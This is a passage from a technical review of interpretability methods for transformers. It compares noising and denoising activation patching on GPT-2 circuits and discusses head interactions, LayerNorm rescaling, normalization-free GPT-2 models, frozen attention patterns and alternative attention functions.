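| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
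| Greater-than | The last two digits of a year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The corrupted prompt replaces 32 with 01.

The paper's explanation for the pattern is that the more the two prompts differ, the further the activations move and the larger the interaction becomes. The formula supports this, and the interaction grew roughly linearly when the researchers gradually moved six heads' outputs from clean to corrupted values. The very low correlations in the larger models may overstate the problem somewhat. Those models have many more heads, most of which probably do almost nothing on a given task, and small differences can reorder heads whose effects are near zero.

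Using a close pair of prompts reduces the interaction, but only by leaving part of the mechanism untested. When the corrupted prompt just swaps the two names, noising and denoising give nearly the same results, but none of the circuit's four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names. These heads help detect that a name occurs twice, and the sentence still has a repeated name after the swap.

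### What happens to the indirect-object heads

The largest disagreements in GPT-2 small involve the most important heads. The values below are changes in the logit difference, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Each corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. A positive value means the head's clean output helps the model.

| Head | Type | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
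| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | −0.443 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 ranks first under denoising and twelfth under noising. Head 9.6 goes from the second most helpful of 144 heads under denoising to the third most harmful under noising. A researcher who used only noising, the more common procedure, would conclude that the model does better without head 9.6, one of its main Name Movers.

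The final normalization can explain little of this. If replacing head 9.9's output shortened the stream by 5 percent, a logit difference of about 3.5 would grow by only 0.18. Most of the −2.281 probably comes from later heads. In the clean run, "Mary" appears in the text, so head 10.7 can attend back to it and suppress the Name Mover's prediction. Other heads can also copy the name if head 9.9 doesn't. The corrupted run has no "Mary" to attend to, so other heads neither suppress nor duplicate the name that head 9.9 writes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't trace the interaction to particular mechanisms, but this explanation fits the known behavior of these heads.

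Denoising misses a different set of heads. Induction head 5.5 and S-Inhibition head 8.6 show effects near zero because their effects depend on other heads that remain corrupted. Restoring the signal that a name occurs twice doesn't help when there is no "Mary" for the Name Movers to copy. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's heads that detect or prepare this signal in the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them that high.

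The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

### Changing several heads at once

Ablating more heads can do less damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced heads' outputs with their outputs on the corrupted prompt. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing all of them did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so the result isn't due to a few unusual sentences.

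The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact and hurt it when the circuit is gone, so no single number can describe their contribution. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because without the circuit they push the model toward the wrong name.

For any set of heads, the joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every pair, every group of three, and so on up to the whole set. For the 26 heads of the circuit, that makes about 67 million interaction terms. Single-head experiments determine none of them. For two heads $A$ and $B$, there is just one:

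$$\text{interaction}(A, B) = \text{joint drop} - \text{drop from } A - \text{drop from } B .$$

It also equals the change in either head's effect once the other is gone. A positive value means that each head matters more without the other, as with backups, and a negative value means that each matters less. (This sign is the reverse of the one in the four-run formula, so the redundancy in the two-head example is −0.309 there and +0.309 here.)

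Interactions between real heads and layers can be negative or positive. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a head that detects repetition have negative interactions, of up to −0.503, as expected when one head supplies another's input. On the greater-than task, ablating MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating layer 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects. Each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other. Earlier work on the task had not tested them together.

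*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) finds interactions between heads when models continue repeated text. It measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears, then mean-ablates five induction heads, a larger community of heads, and the rest of that community without the five. In four models, the improvement lost by ablating the five heads plus that lost by ablating the rest adds up to well over the amount lost by ablating the whole community. Adding single effects would therefore overstate the damage here, but it understates the damage for the Name Movers and their backups. In GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, ablating the five induction heads removes less than 5 percent of the improvement.

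### Interactions that single patches cannot reveal

A researcher can patch every head separately, with many different replacement values, and still completely miss an interaction between heads. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out when this happens by examining which combinations of outputs an experiment can reach.

Suppose head $A$ feeds head $B$, and one number describes each output, $a$ and $b$, both zero in the clean run. If the experimenter patches $A$, head $B$ recomputes its output; say it always moves to $b = a/2$. If the experimenter patches $B$, head $A$ stays at zero, because it comes earlier. Now compare two rules for the output:

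$$y = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = a + b + a\left(b - \tfrac{a}{2}\right).$$

| Patch | $a$ | $b$ | Additive rule | Rule with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| $B$ only | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Single patches only test combinations where $a = 0$ or $b = a/2$. The extra term is zero in all of these, so single patches cannot distinguish the two rules, however many are run.

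What can hide in this way depends on how $A$ influences $B$. Kadu and colleagues prove the following for interactions that are polynomials in $a$ and $b$:

| Connection from $A$ to $B$ | Lowest degree of an interaction that can hide |
|---|---|
| Affine (a straight line) | 2 |
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | 5 |
| Softmax | None can hide |

A hidden term must be zero along the whole curve that $B$ follows when $A$ changes, and also wherever $A$ keeps its clean value $a_0$. For a straight line, the product of two simple factors is enough. For normalization, the curve has the form $b = \beta + \omega a / \sqrt{\kappa a^2 + \epsilon}$. Squaring removes the root and leaves the condition

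$$(b - \beta)^2 (\kappa a^2 + \epsilon) - \omega^2 a^2 = 0,$$

which has degree 4, and the factor $(a - a_0)$ adds one more. The softmax curve contains an exponential, which no polynomial can match along its whole length. A more curved connection thus makes simple interactions easier to detect, because patching $A$ carries $B$ through more varied combinations.

Normalization therefore creates interactions when it sits between the heads and the output, but it also makes simple interactions easier to detect when it sits between one head and the next. The second effect doesn't help with heads in the same layer, which don't feed each other. In the opening example, removing either head lowers the readout by 0.245. That is consistent with an additive rule, which predicts a readout of 0.309 with both heads removed. The true value is zero, but finding this requires removing both heads together.

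Single patches leave more undetermined as the number of heads grows. With two heads, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients. If the connections are straight lines, single patches determine only 7 independent combinations of these coefficients, which leaves 30 percent of the degrees of freedom undetermined. With five heads, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4 percent undetermined.

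### Measurements in 185 runs

Real connections are not exact curves, so Kadu and colleagues examined the combinations that patching reaches in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each of their 185 runs covers a pair of attention layers on one of five tasks and represents each layer's output by a single number. Single-site patching always gave some evidence about every cubic interaction, because the recomputed outputs scatter around the predicted curve, but that evidence was often very weak.

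For each run, the researchers fitted a straight line to the connection and wrote down the interaction that the line would hide. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square of this term was more than ten times larger when they patched both layers than when they patched one at a time, so its typical size was at least three times larger. In 180 runs, the advantage of joint patching was greater for this term than for 95 percent of randomly chosen terms.

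These figures show only how visible an interaction would be if the model had one. The researchers also chose this analysis after inspecting the runs, and many runs share prompts. When they grouped the runs by task, model and prompt, every run in 28 of the 38 groups met the factor-of-ten threshold.

### Does a Name Mover's effect carry over?

To find out whether an interaction exists, Kadu and colleagues add the combinations that single patches leave out. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when the experimenter forces an upstream head to output $u$ and a downstream head to output $v$, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. The transport contrast is

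$$T(u, v) = \left[Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0)\right] - \left[Y(0, v) - Y(0, 0)\right].$$

The first bracket is the downstream head's effect after the upstream head has changed, and the second is its effect while the upstream head is clean. If $T$ is zero, the measured effect still holds after the upstream head changes. Patching one head at a time gives only two of the four runs, $Y(0, v)$ and $Y(0, 0)$.

The researchers paired the four S-Inhibition heads of GPT-2 small with the three Name Movers on three prompts, and kept 31 of the 36 combinations after screening. For each, they tested 256 pairs of replacement outputs. The Name Mover's effect hardly changed:

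| Shift in the Name Mover's effect | Median over 31 runs |
|---|---|
| Typical shift (root mean square) | 0.007 logits |
| Typical shift as a share of the effect | 2.62% |
| Largest shift in a run as a share of the effect | 17.4% |

This is good evidence against assuming that interactions are always large. A preregistered repetition on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates gave a similar result. In all eight templates, the typical shift stayed below the preset limits of 0.10 logits and 1 percent of the range of the Name Mover's effect. The second limit is looser than it sounds because that range was about six and a half times the typical effect in the original runs. The researchers also set both limits after seeing those runs.

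A cubic formula fitted to single-site data predicted $T$ with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero. The extra runs were therefore necessary, even though $T$ turned out to be close to zero.

In a planned comparison, Kadu and colleagues repeated the test with four early heads that have no known role in the task, to see whether S-Inhibition heads interact with Name Movers more than arbitrary heads do. The shifts exceeded ten times the computation's numerical noise in all 281 runs for the S-Inhibition heads, but in only 111 of 268 runs for the control heads. The preregistered rule required at least 90 percent in both groups, so the researchers draw no conclusion from the comparison and treat the whole result as exploratory. A clearer difference would still have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are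 in layers 7 and 8. The unresolved comparison doesn't affect the finding that the shifts are small in absolute terms.

### Why the two sets of results differ

An interaction of −2.281 for head 9.9 and a typical shift of 2.62 percent for the Name Movers can both be right, because the experiments change different things around the head. Both force the Name Mover's output in the mixed runs, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues switch everything else to a prompt with other names, while Kadu and colleagues change one S-Inhibition head and keep the original sentence. This makes $\delta_R$ in the curvature formula far smaller in the Kadu experiment. "Mary" also remains in the text there, so later heads can still suppress or copy the name.

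Rescaling alone could roughly account for a shift of a few percent. If changing the S-Inhibition head alters the length of the final stream by 2 percent, the effect of a fixed Name Mover output also changes by about 2 percent. The experiment doesn't separate rescaling from other causes.

The two papers also define the interaction between a pair of heads differently. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablate an upstream head $A$ alone, the downstream head $B$ recomputes its output. Write $v_u$ for that recomputed output. Their pairwise interaction then splits into two parts:

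$$\text{interaction}(A, B) = \left[Y(u, v_u) - Y(u, 0)\right] - T(u, v) .$$

The bracket measures what happens because $A$ changes the output of $B$. S-Inhibition heads work mainly this way, by changing where later heads attend. Kadu and colleagues deliberately remove this part by forcing the Name Mover's output, and note that their test does not measure it. A pair of heads can therefore have a large interaction under one definition and almost none under the other.

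For example, ablating head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head, halves the negative effect of Negative Name Mover 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Head 10.7 attends to names much as the Name Movers do, so ablating 8.6 probably changes what 10.7 writes. $T$ describes how the output combines two given vectors, but predicting the result of ablating both heads requires the full interaction.

### Do the backups interact with the Name Movers?

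Vaidyanathan and colleagues report another small interaction, and this one seems to conflict with the evidence for self-repair. Three of the eight Backup Name Movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by contrast, found that the backups' combined direct contribution roughly triples when the Name Movers are gone. The results for all eight backups show where the difference lies:

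| Backup | Loss from ablating it, Name Movers present | Change when the Name Movers are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 9.7 | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 10.1 | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 10.2 | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 10.6 | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 10.10 | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 11.2 | −0.359 | +0.596 |
| 11.9 | 0.045 | +0.066 |

The average change in the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues is 0.13. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average loss from ablating a backup rose by 0.06. As a group, then, the backups interact with the Name Movers at least as strongly in the Vaidyanathan experiment. Head 11.2 accounts for more than half of the total change there, but the other seven heads average 0.07.

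Removing the Name Movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) cannot change the output of head 9.0. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer as head 9.0 and read the same stream, and head 10.0 comes later. The effect of head 9.0 could change only through later layers or a different normalization factor, and the measured change is close to zero. The same holds for head 9.7.

A head labeled "backup" does not necessarily respond to the removal of the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads because their direct effect exceeded a 2 percent threshold after the Name Movers were removed, and they called the choice of eight arbitrary. A head can pass that test without contributing any more than it did before. The three heads with almost no interaction are among the four that already behaved like Name Movers in the intact model.

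The difference in ablation methods could still explain part of the gap for heads 10.1 and 10.10. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets the Name Movers' outputs to zero by default, which leaves the name missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues insert outputs from a prompt with three other names, so the Name Movers may write a wrong name instead. Later heads may respond differently to a wrong name than to a missing one.

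The available checks suggest that the replacement is not the main cause. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its ranking with four kinds of replacement, and the eight backups stood out each time. The AUC was 0.941 for zeros, 0.974 for means, 0.961 for resampled outputs and 0.963 for random vectors with matching averages and spreads. But the resampled outputs came from ordinary indirect-object prompts, not from prompts with three unrelated names. A high AUC for the group also doesn't show that every head in it responds. On the greater-than task, mean and resample ablation gave all six pairs of early MLP layers interactions of the same sign and similar size, though that comparison didn't include zeros.

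The choice of measure may matter more. A head's direct contribution can rise without its removal doing more harm, because other heads may compensate for its loss in turn. This may be why, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, holding the backups at their original outputs caused a loss only half as large as their gain in direct contribution. Neither paper reports results for heads 10.1 and 10.10 with both zeros and outputs from three-name prompts as replacements, so the effect of the choice of replacement is unknown for those heads.

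## Does freezing or removing normalization give better estimates?

A researcher can keep rescaling out of an ablation by freezing the normalization factor, which means recording it in the unmodified run and dividing by the recorded value in the ablated run. In the earlier example, a last-layer head contributes 0.30 to a logit of 12. Ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.06 in an ordinary ablation and by 0.30 with the factor frozen. Both numbers are exact, but only the first includes the effect of rescaling.

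### What a frozen run measures

Freezing blocks a spillover, so the result depends on how much the experimenter freezes.

| What the experimenter freezes | What can still respond to the ablation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything downstream |
| The final normalization factor | Later components, and the factors inside the model |
| All normalization factors | Later attention and MLP layers, but only to the missing output |
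| All factors and attention patterns | Later MLP layers, and the content that heads copy |
| All later components and the final factor | Nothing, which leaves the direct effect |

Heckman and colleagues faced the same choice when they held wages fixed or let them adjust.

Freezing the normalization factor is the right way to divide a run's logit among components, because only the contributions computed with the original factor add up to that logit. Freezing also suits tests of whether rescaling caused a result, as when *Conditional Co-Ablation* checked its backup heads. It is unsuitable for predicting how a pruned model will behave, because that model will recompute the factor when it runs.

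A frozen run also puts the model in a state it never enters in a normal run. RMSNorm always returns a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and an ablation removes (3, 0). Normalizing the remaining (0, 4) with the old factor gives about (0, 1.13), which is 20 percent shorter than the vectors the next layer normally receives. This does little harm at the final normalization, because the unembedding is linear. Inside the model, an MLP layer or a head's softmax may respond to the short vector in an unusual way. The problem is slight when one head changes the length by a percent or two, but it grows when an ablation removes many components at once.

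Freezing a normalization factor at its original value leaves the unmodified run unchanged. Replacing it with one average for all texts is a much bigger intervention. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this on every LayerNorm in GPT-2 small at once and broke the model beyond repair, with its loss staying far above 20, compared with about 3 normally.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

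The model survived when Heimersheim replaced the LayerNorms gradually and kept training it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 XL. Their replacement is

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, the average standard deviation at the moment of replacement. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so the whole map is now linear apart from a constant, and components no longer share a factor that can change.

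The researchers first replaced the LayerNorm before the first MLP layer, trained the model for a few steps until the loss settled, and moved on to the next MLP layer. After the MLP layers, they replaced the LayerNorms that feed queries and keys, then those that feed values, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra term in the training loss penalized differences in the stream's standard deviation between token positions, which kept the constant close to the actual standard deviation at each position. The process took 300 to 800 training steps, depending on the model's size. As a control, they trained copies with LayerNorm intact for the same number of steps.

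In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) remove the LayerNorms together instead. Each LayerNorm outputs a weighted mix of its usual output and that of a fixed linear map, and the weight on the usual output falls from one to zero during training. They tested one version that keeps the final LayerNorm and one that also removes it. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, where lower is better.

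| Model | Control with LayerNorm | Baroni and colleagues, none left | Kanavalau and colleagues, final one kept | Kanavalau and colleagues, none left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

Removing normalization increases the loss only slightly on this kind of text, though Baroni and colleagues found that longer training did not eliminate the increase. The increase can be larger on other text. On The Pile, their version of GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130 but a median of 1.09, because it was extremely overconfident on a few sequences. The two XL models of Kanavalau and colleagues had mean losses of 2.53 and 2.65 on the same dataset.

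The final LayerNorm is the hardest to remove because it keeps the logits unchanged when the residual stream doubles in length. Without it, doubling the stream doubles every logit, which lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. Kanavalau and colleagues saw logits grow rapidly for this reason and had to add a penalty that pulls the stream toward a fixed length. Their more stable version keeps the final LayerNorm and therefore the spillover that all components share there.

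None of these studies uses a model larger than GPT-2 XL, which is small by current standards. Kanavalau and colleagues also trained models from scratch, but only up to 30 million parameters, and they do not claim that the method works for models with billions of parameters.

### The 49 percent error

Baroni and colleagues used their models to check direct logit attribution, a common method that computes a component's contribution with the original normalization factor ($D_k$ from earlier). They compared it with the drop in the logit after subtracting the component's output from the final stream and normalizing again, with all other components' outputs unchanged. They call this drop the direct effect, a name that most of the papers discussed so far use for $D_k$.

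The LayerNorm identity gives the gap between the two. If $S'$ is the factor after the subtraction, then

$$D_k - \text{drop} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\mathrm{logit} - D_k\right).$$

The right side is the rescaling of everything the other components contribute. In the example with a logit of 12, it is 0.0204 × 11.7, or 0.24, the difference between 0.30 and 0.06.

The researchers measured the gap for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average size of the gap by the average size of the drop.

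| Version of GPT-2 small | Average gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Further training, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Further training, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since $S$ and $S'$ are the same constant in the last model. In the control, further training alone did not close the gap. The main finding is the 49 percent, which measures the size of the final normalization's spillover on ordinary text. It counts as an error only if a researcher uses $D_k$ to predict what happens when the factor can adjust.

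The figure can't be used as a correction factor either. Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between the gap and the drop across samples, so they divided one average by the other. The figure also isn't comparable with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, which is a share of $D_k$ on the tokens where a head matters most. It applies to single logits, and the gap for a logit difference is often smaller in absolute terms.

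### Why attribution patching did not improve

Researchers had also blamed LayerNorm for the errors of attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. A gradient through LayerNorm misses any change along the stream's own direction, because a tiny step in that direction changes only the stream's length, which LayerNorm normalizes away. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect-object prompts by patching the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the average error. It was slightly larger without LayerNorm, by 0.026, but the difference varied between layers with a standard deviation of 0.082.

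Removing LayerNorm makes direct logit attribution exact, because LayerNorm is the only nonlinear step between the final residual stream and the logits. But the effect of a patch in an early layer still passes through every later softmax and MLP nonlinearity, including the saturated softmaxes that cause errors in AtP. Errors from different steps can also have opposite signs, so removing one may increase the total error.

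Changing several of these steps together gives much better estimates. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) leaves the forward run alone but computes the gradient as if normalization factors, attention weights and part of each MLP nonlinearity were constants. On the same task, the paper compared the estimates with real patches in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The comparison doesn't show how much each constant contributed.

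Ignoring a spillover improves a prediction of patching, even though patching lets the spillover happen, because a patch is a large change and a gradient describes a tiny one. Suppose a patch turns a stream from (5, 0) to (3, 4), which has the same length. Dividing both by 5 gives the true change in direction, (−0.4, 0.8). Holding the normalization factor constant gives the same estimate, but the ordinary gradient gives (0, 0.8) because it discards the part along the original stream. Holding the factor constant is accurate whenever a patch turns the stream without changing its length much, which is likely when the two prompts are similar.

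MLP nonlinearities behave in a similar way. GELU, the function in GPT-2's MLP layers, has its minimum near −0.75, where its value is −0.17 and its slope is almost zero. If a patch moves a neuron's input from −0.75 to 0, its output rises by 0.17, but the gradient predicts no change. RelP uses the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve, and predicts a rise of 0.17.

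### What a substitute model can show

Models without LayerNorm can predict text almost as well using constant factors. Heimersheim takes this as evidence that freezing the factors probably hides nothing important in the original model, but notes that the original fails completely if the factors are made constant without further training. The inference is weaker than it sounds, because that training may have moved a function of LayerNorm to other parts of the network or removed it altogether.

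Baroni and colleagues found that confidence neurons lose their function when normalization is removed. These are neurons in the last MLP layer that write a long vector, which changes all logits by about the same amount. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these neurons have almost no effect on the probabilities when the normalization factor is frozen. When the factor is free to change, the long vector raises it, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. Almost all of these neurons' effect is therefore a spillover.

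When the researchers mean-ablated the three clearest example neurons in GPT-2 medium, the loss changed in the original model, changed less in the control, and did not change in the model without LayerNorm. An experimenter who froze the normalization factor in the original model would have concluded that these neurons do nothing. The predictions of the model without LayerNorm were also too confident, with their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

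Removing LayerNorm changed other internals as well. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The share of heads that use the first token as an attention sink fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using their models in place of the originals. A result from a model without LayerNorm is a hypothesis about GPT-2. The control helps to test it, because any difference from GPT-2 that also appears in the control comes from the extra training.

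Some researchers study the substitute model for its own sake. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) wanted circuits simple enough for a program to prove statements about them. He took a model the size of GPT-2 small that already used simpler attention and MLP functions and removed all 25 LayerNorms, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. After further changes, including replacing attention heads with short programs, he proved that a three-connection circuit chooses the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The proof covers the rebuilt model, not the one he started from. Removing normalization didn't make every circuit small, since an exact circuit for a similar task with brackets needed all 144 heads.

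*IG-Lens* (2026) divides up the output without freezing or removing normalization. It adds up gradients along a path through the normalization to give each layer a share of the change in the answer's probability, and the shares sum exactly to the total change. These shares include the effect of the rescaling, so they don't isolate what a layer contributes at a fixed scale.

### Frozen attention patterns

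Freezing attention patterns leaves out more than freezing a normalization scale, because where a head attends is often the main thing to explain. Anthropic's attribution graphs map how a model's features, the concepts it represents internally, influence one another on one prompt. They treat attention patterns as constants so that these influences can be summed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a text about "Aunt Sally" and predicts "Sally" after a second "Aunt". The graph shows that the model copied "Sally" from the earlier mention, but not why its heads attended there.

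Their remedy uses the fact that a score is a product of two sums. If the stream at the reading position is $\sum_a f_a$ and the stream at the other position is $\sum_b g_b$, with one term per feature, then

$$s = \sum_a \sum_b f_a^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_b ,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. (If the model normalizes the stream first, the method replaces that step with a linear approximation.) Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In the example, the heads look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the second feature from what the heads could match at "Sally", the model began predicting generic aunts' names.

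The sum explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A pair of features that adds 3 to every token's score changes no weights. Kamath and colleagues list this competition between tokens as an open limitation, since a researcher still has to search by hand for the features that turned attention away from other tokens. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe the core remaining problem as explaining why models attend where they do.

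The Aunt Sally experiment also shows how much other heads can compensate. To change the prediction, the researchers had to alter roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many.

How much freezing attention patterns distorts a result depends on the intervention. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patched the residual stream at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models, mostly on short template sentences. When they copied the whole state from another prompt, freezing all later attention patterns preserved 90 percent of the summed effect. When they copied only the part along a single direction, trained to change the answer, freezing attention removed 39 percent of the effect.

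In one case, copying the whole state at a verb moved the answer 9 percent of the way toward the other prompt's answer, while copying only the trained direction moved it 86 percent. Freezing attention removed nearly all of this difference, because the direction had increased attention to the verb and the natural state had not. Frozen attention is therefore a fair approximation for natural replacements on these tasks, at least for total effects, but it can still hide the effect of a single site that works through attention.

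Holding attention weights constant can help estimates too. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies relevance scores, which divide a model's output among its input words by passing credit backward through the layers. One version passes credit through both the attention weights and the values, while another treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values. In BERT, an older 12-layer text model, the researchers compared both versions with leave-one-out effects, meaning the change in output when they mask one word.

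| Dataset | Credit through weights and values | Weights held constant |
|---|---|---|
| SST (single sentences) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The numbers are correlations with the leave-one-out effects. The gain on single sentences came mostly from the middle and later layers, and the fuller method sometimes did better in early layers. There was hardly any gain on film reviews. You et al. suggest that words in longer texts give the model more overlapping information.

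Masking a word lets the remaining attention weights grow, so the leave-one-out effects include that spillover. The better correlation means that in those layers a linear estimate of how softmax responds was worse than no estimate, not that the spillover is small. The same pattern appears in RelP.

### Attention without a fixed sum

A more radical option is to build models whose attention weights need not sum to one. The simplest proposal, known as "off by one" softmax, adds 1 to the denominator:

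$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

A head can now give almost no weight to any of the real tokens. But the extra 1 is equivalent to an additional token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero, so masking token $j$ still multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-\alpha_j)$. The change removes the need for a sink among the real tokens, which eliminates the very large spillover from masking one but leaves the ordinary spillover.

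Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, propose a function that can also give a token a weight of exactly zero:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\max(0,\; e^{s_j} - 1)}{\sum_k \left| e^{s_k} - 1 \right|} .$$

Tokens with negative scores get no weight, but they still count in the denominator. The next table compares the rules for three tokens with $e^{s}$ equal to 3, 2 and 0.5, before and after deleting the third token. The last row is sigmoid attention, where each token's weight depends only on that token's score. Researchers had earlier tried it as a way to avoid sinks.

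| Rule | Weights with all three tokens | Weights without the third | Growth of the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.545, 0.364, 0.091 | 0.600, 0.400 | 10.0% |
| Off by one | 0.462, 0.308, 0.077 | 0.500, 0.333 | 8.3% |
| Softpick | 0.571, 0.286, 0 | 0.667, 0.333 | 16.7% |
| Sigmoid | 0.750, 0.667, 0.333 | 0.750, 0.667 | 0% |

Softpick has the largest spillover here, and it comes from a token with zero weight. Under softmax, such a token can't affect the others, so a researcher can read the possible spillover off the attention map, but this doesn't work under softpick. Masking the token the usual way, by setting its score to minus infinity, also fails because it makes $|e^{s} - 1|$ equal to 1, not 0. In the example, this would raise the denominator from 3.5 to 4 and lower the other two weights. To delete the token, the experimenter has to drop its term from the sum in the denominator.

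Only the sigmoid removes the spillover within a head, so masking a token has the same effect within that head as zeroing its value. Later layers and normalization factors can still change in response.

Softpick does achieve its main purpose of removing attention sinks. Zuhri and colleagues found none in softpick models with 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In the matching softmax models, 63 percent of heads had a sink at the smaller size and 15 percent at the larger. The smaller softpick model's final training loss was only 0.004 higher than its softmax counterpart's. The larger one's was 0.12 higher, and its accuracy on four standard tests was 2.5 to 6 points lower. All of these models were trained from scratch, so a softpick model has no original whose heads it could be used to study, unlike the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm.

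## How should an experiment measure spillovers?

A component can have several different effects, so an experimenter has to choose which one to measure before deciding what to run. Suppose two heads write 3 and 1 along the direction that determines the answer, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to that direction with length 3. As in the earlier example with equal heads, the readout after normalization is $t/\sqrt{t^2+9}$, where $t$ is the total that the heads write. With both heads present, $t = 4$ and the readout is 0.800.

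| Quantity | Question it answers | Head writing 3 | Head writing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | How much does the head add to this output? | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Total effect of removal | How far does the output fall without it? | 0.484 | 0.093 |
| Share of the joint effect | How much of the fall from removing both belongs to it? | 0.595 | 0.205 |
| Effect in a changed context | How far does the output fall if the other head is already gone? | 0.707 | 0.316 |

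The share is the average of the rows above and below it. Only the direct effects and the shares add up to 0.800. All of these numbers are correct, even though the larger head looks three times as important as the smaller one by direct effect, five times as important by removal, and about twice as important by removal when the other head is already gone.

### Three measurements for one head

Take a head that contributes 0.50 to a logit of 12.00. The experimenter zeroes its output and lets progressively more of the model respond.

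| What can respond | Logit | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified run | 12.00 | – |
| Nothing | 11.50 | −0.50, the head's own contribution |
| The final normalization factor | 11.62 | +0.12, passive rescaling |
| Everything | 11.80 | +0.18, the response of later components |

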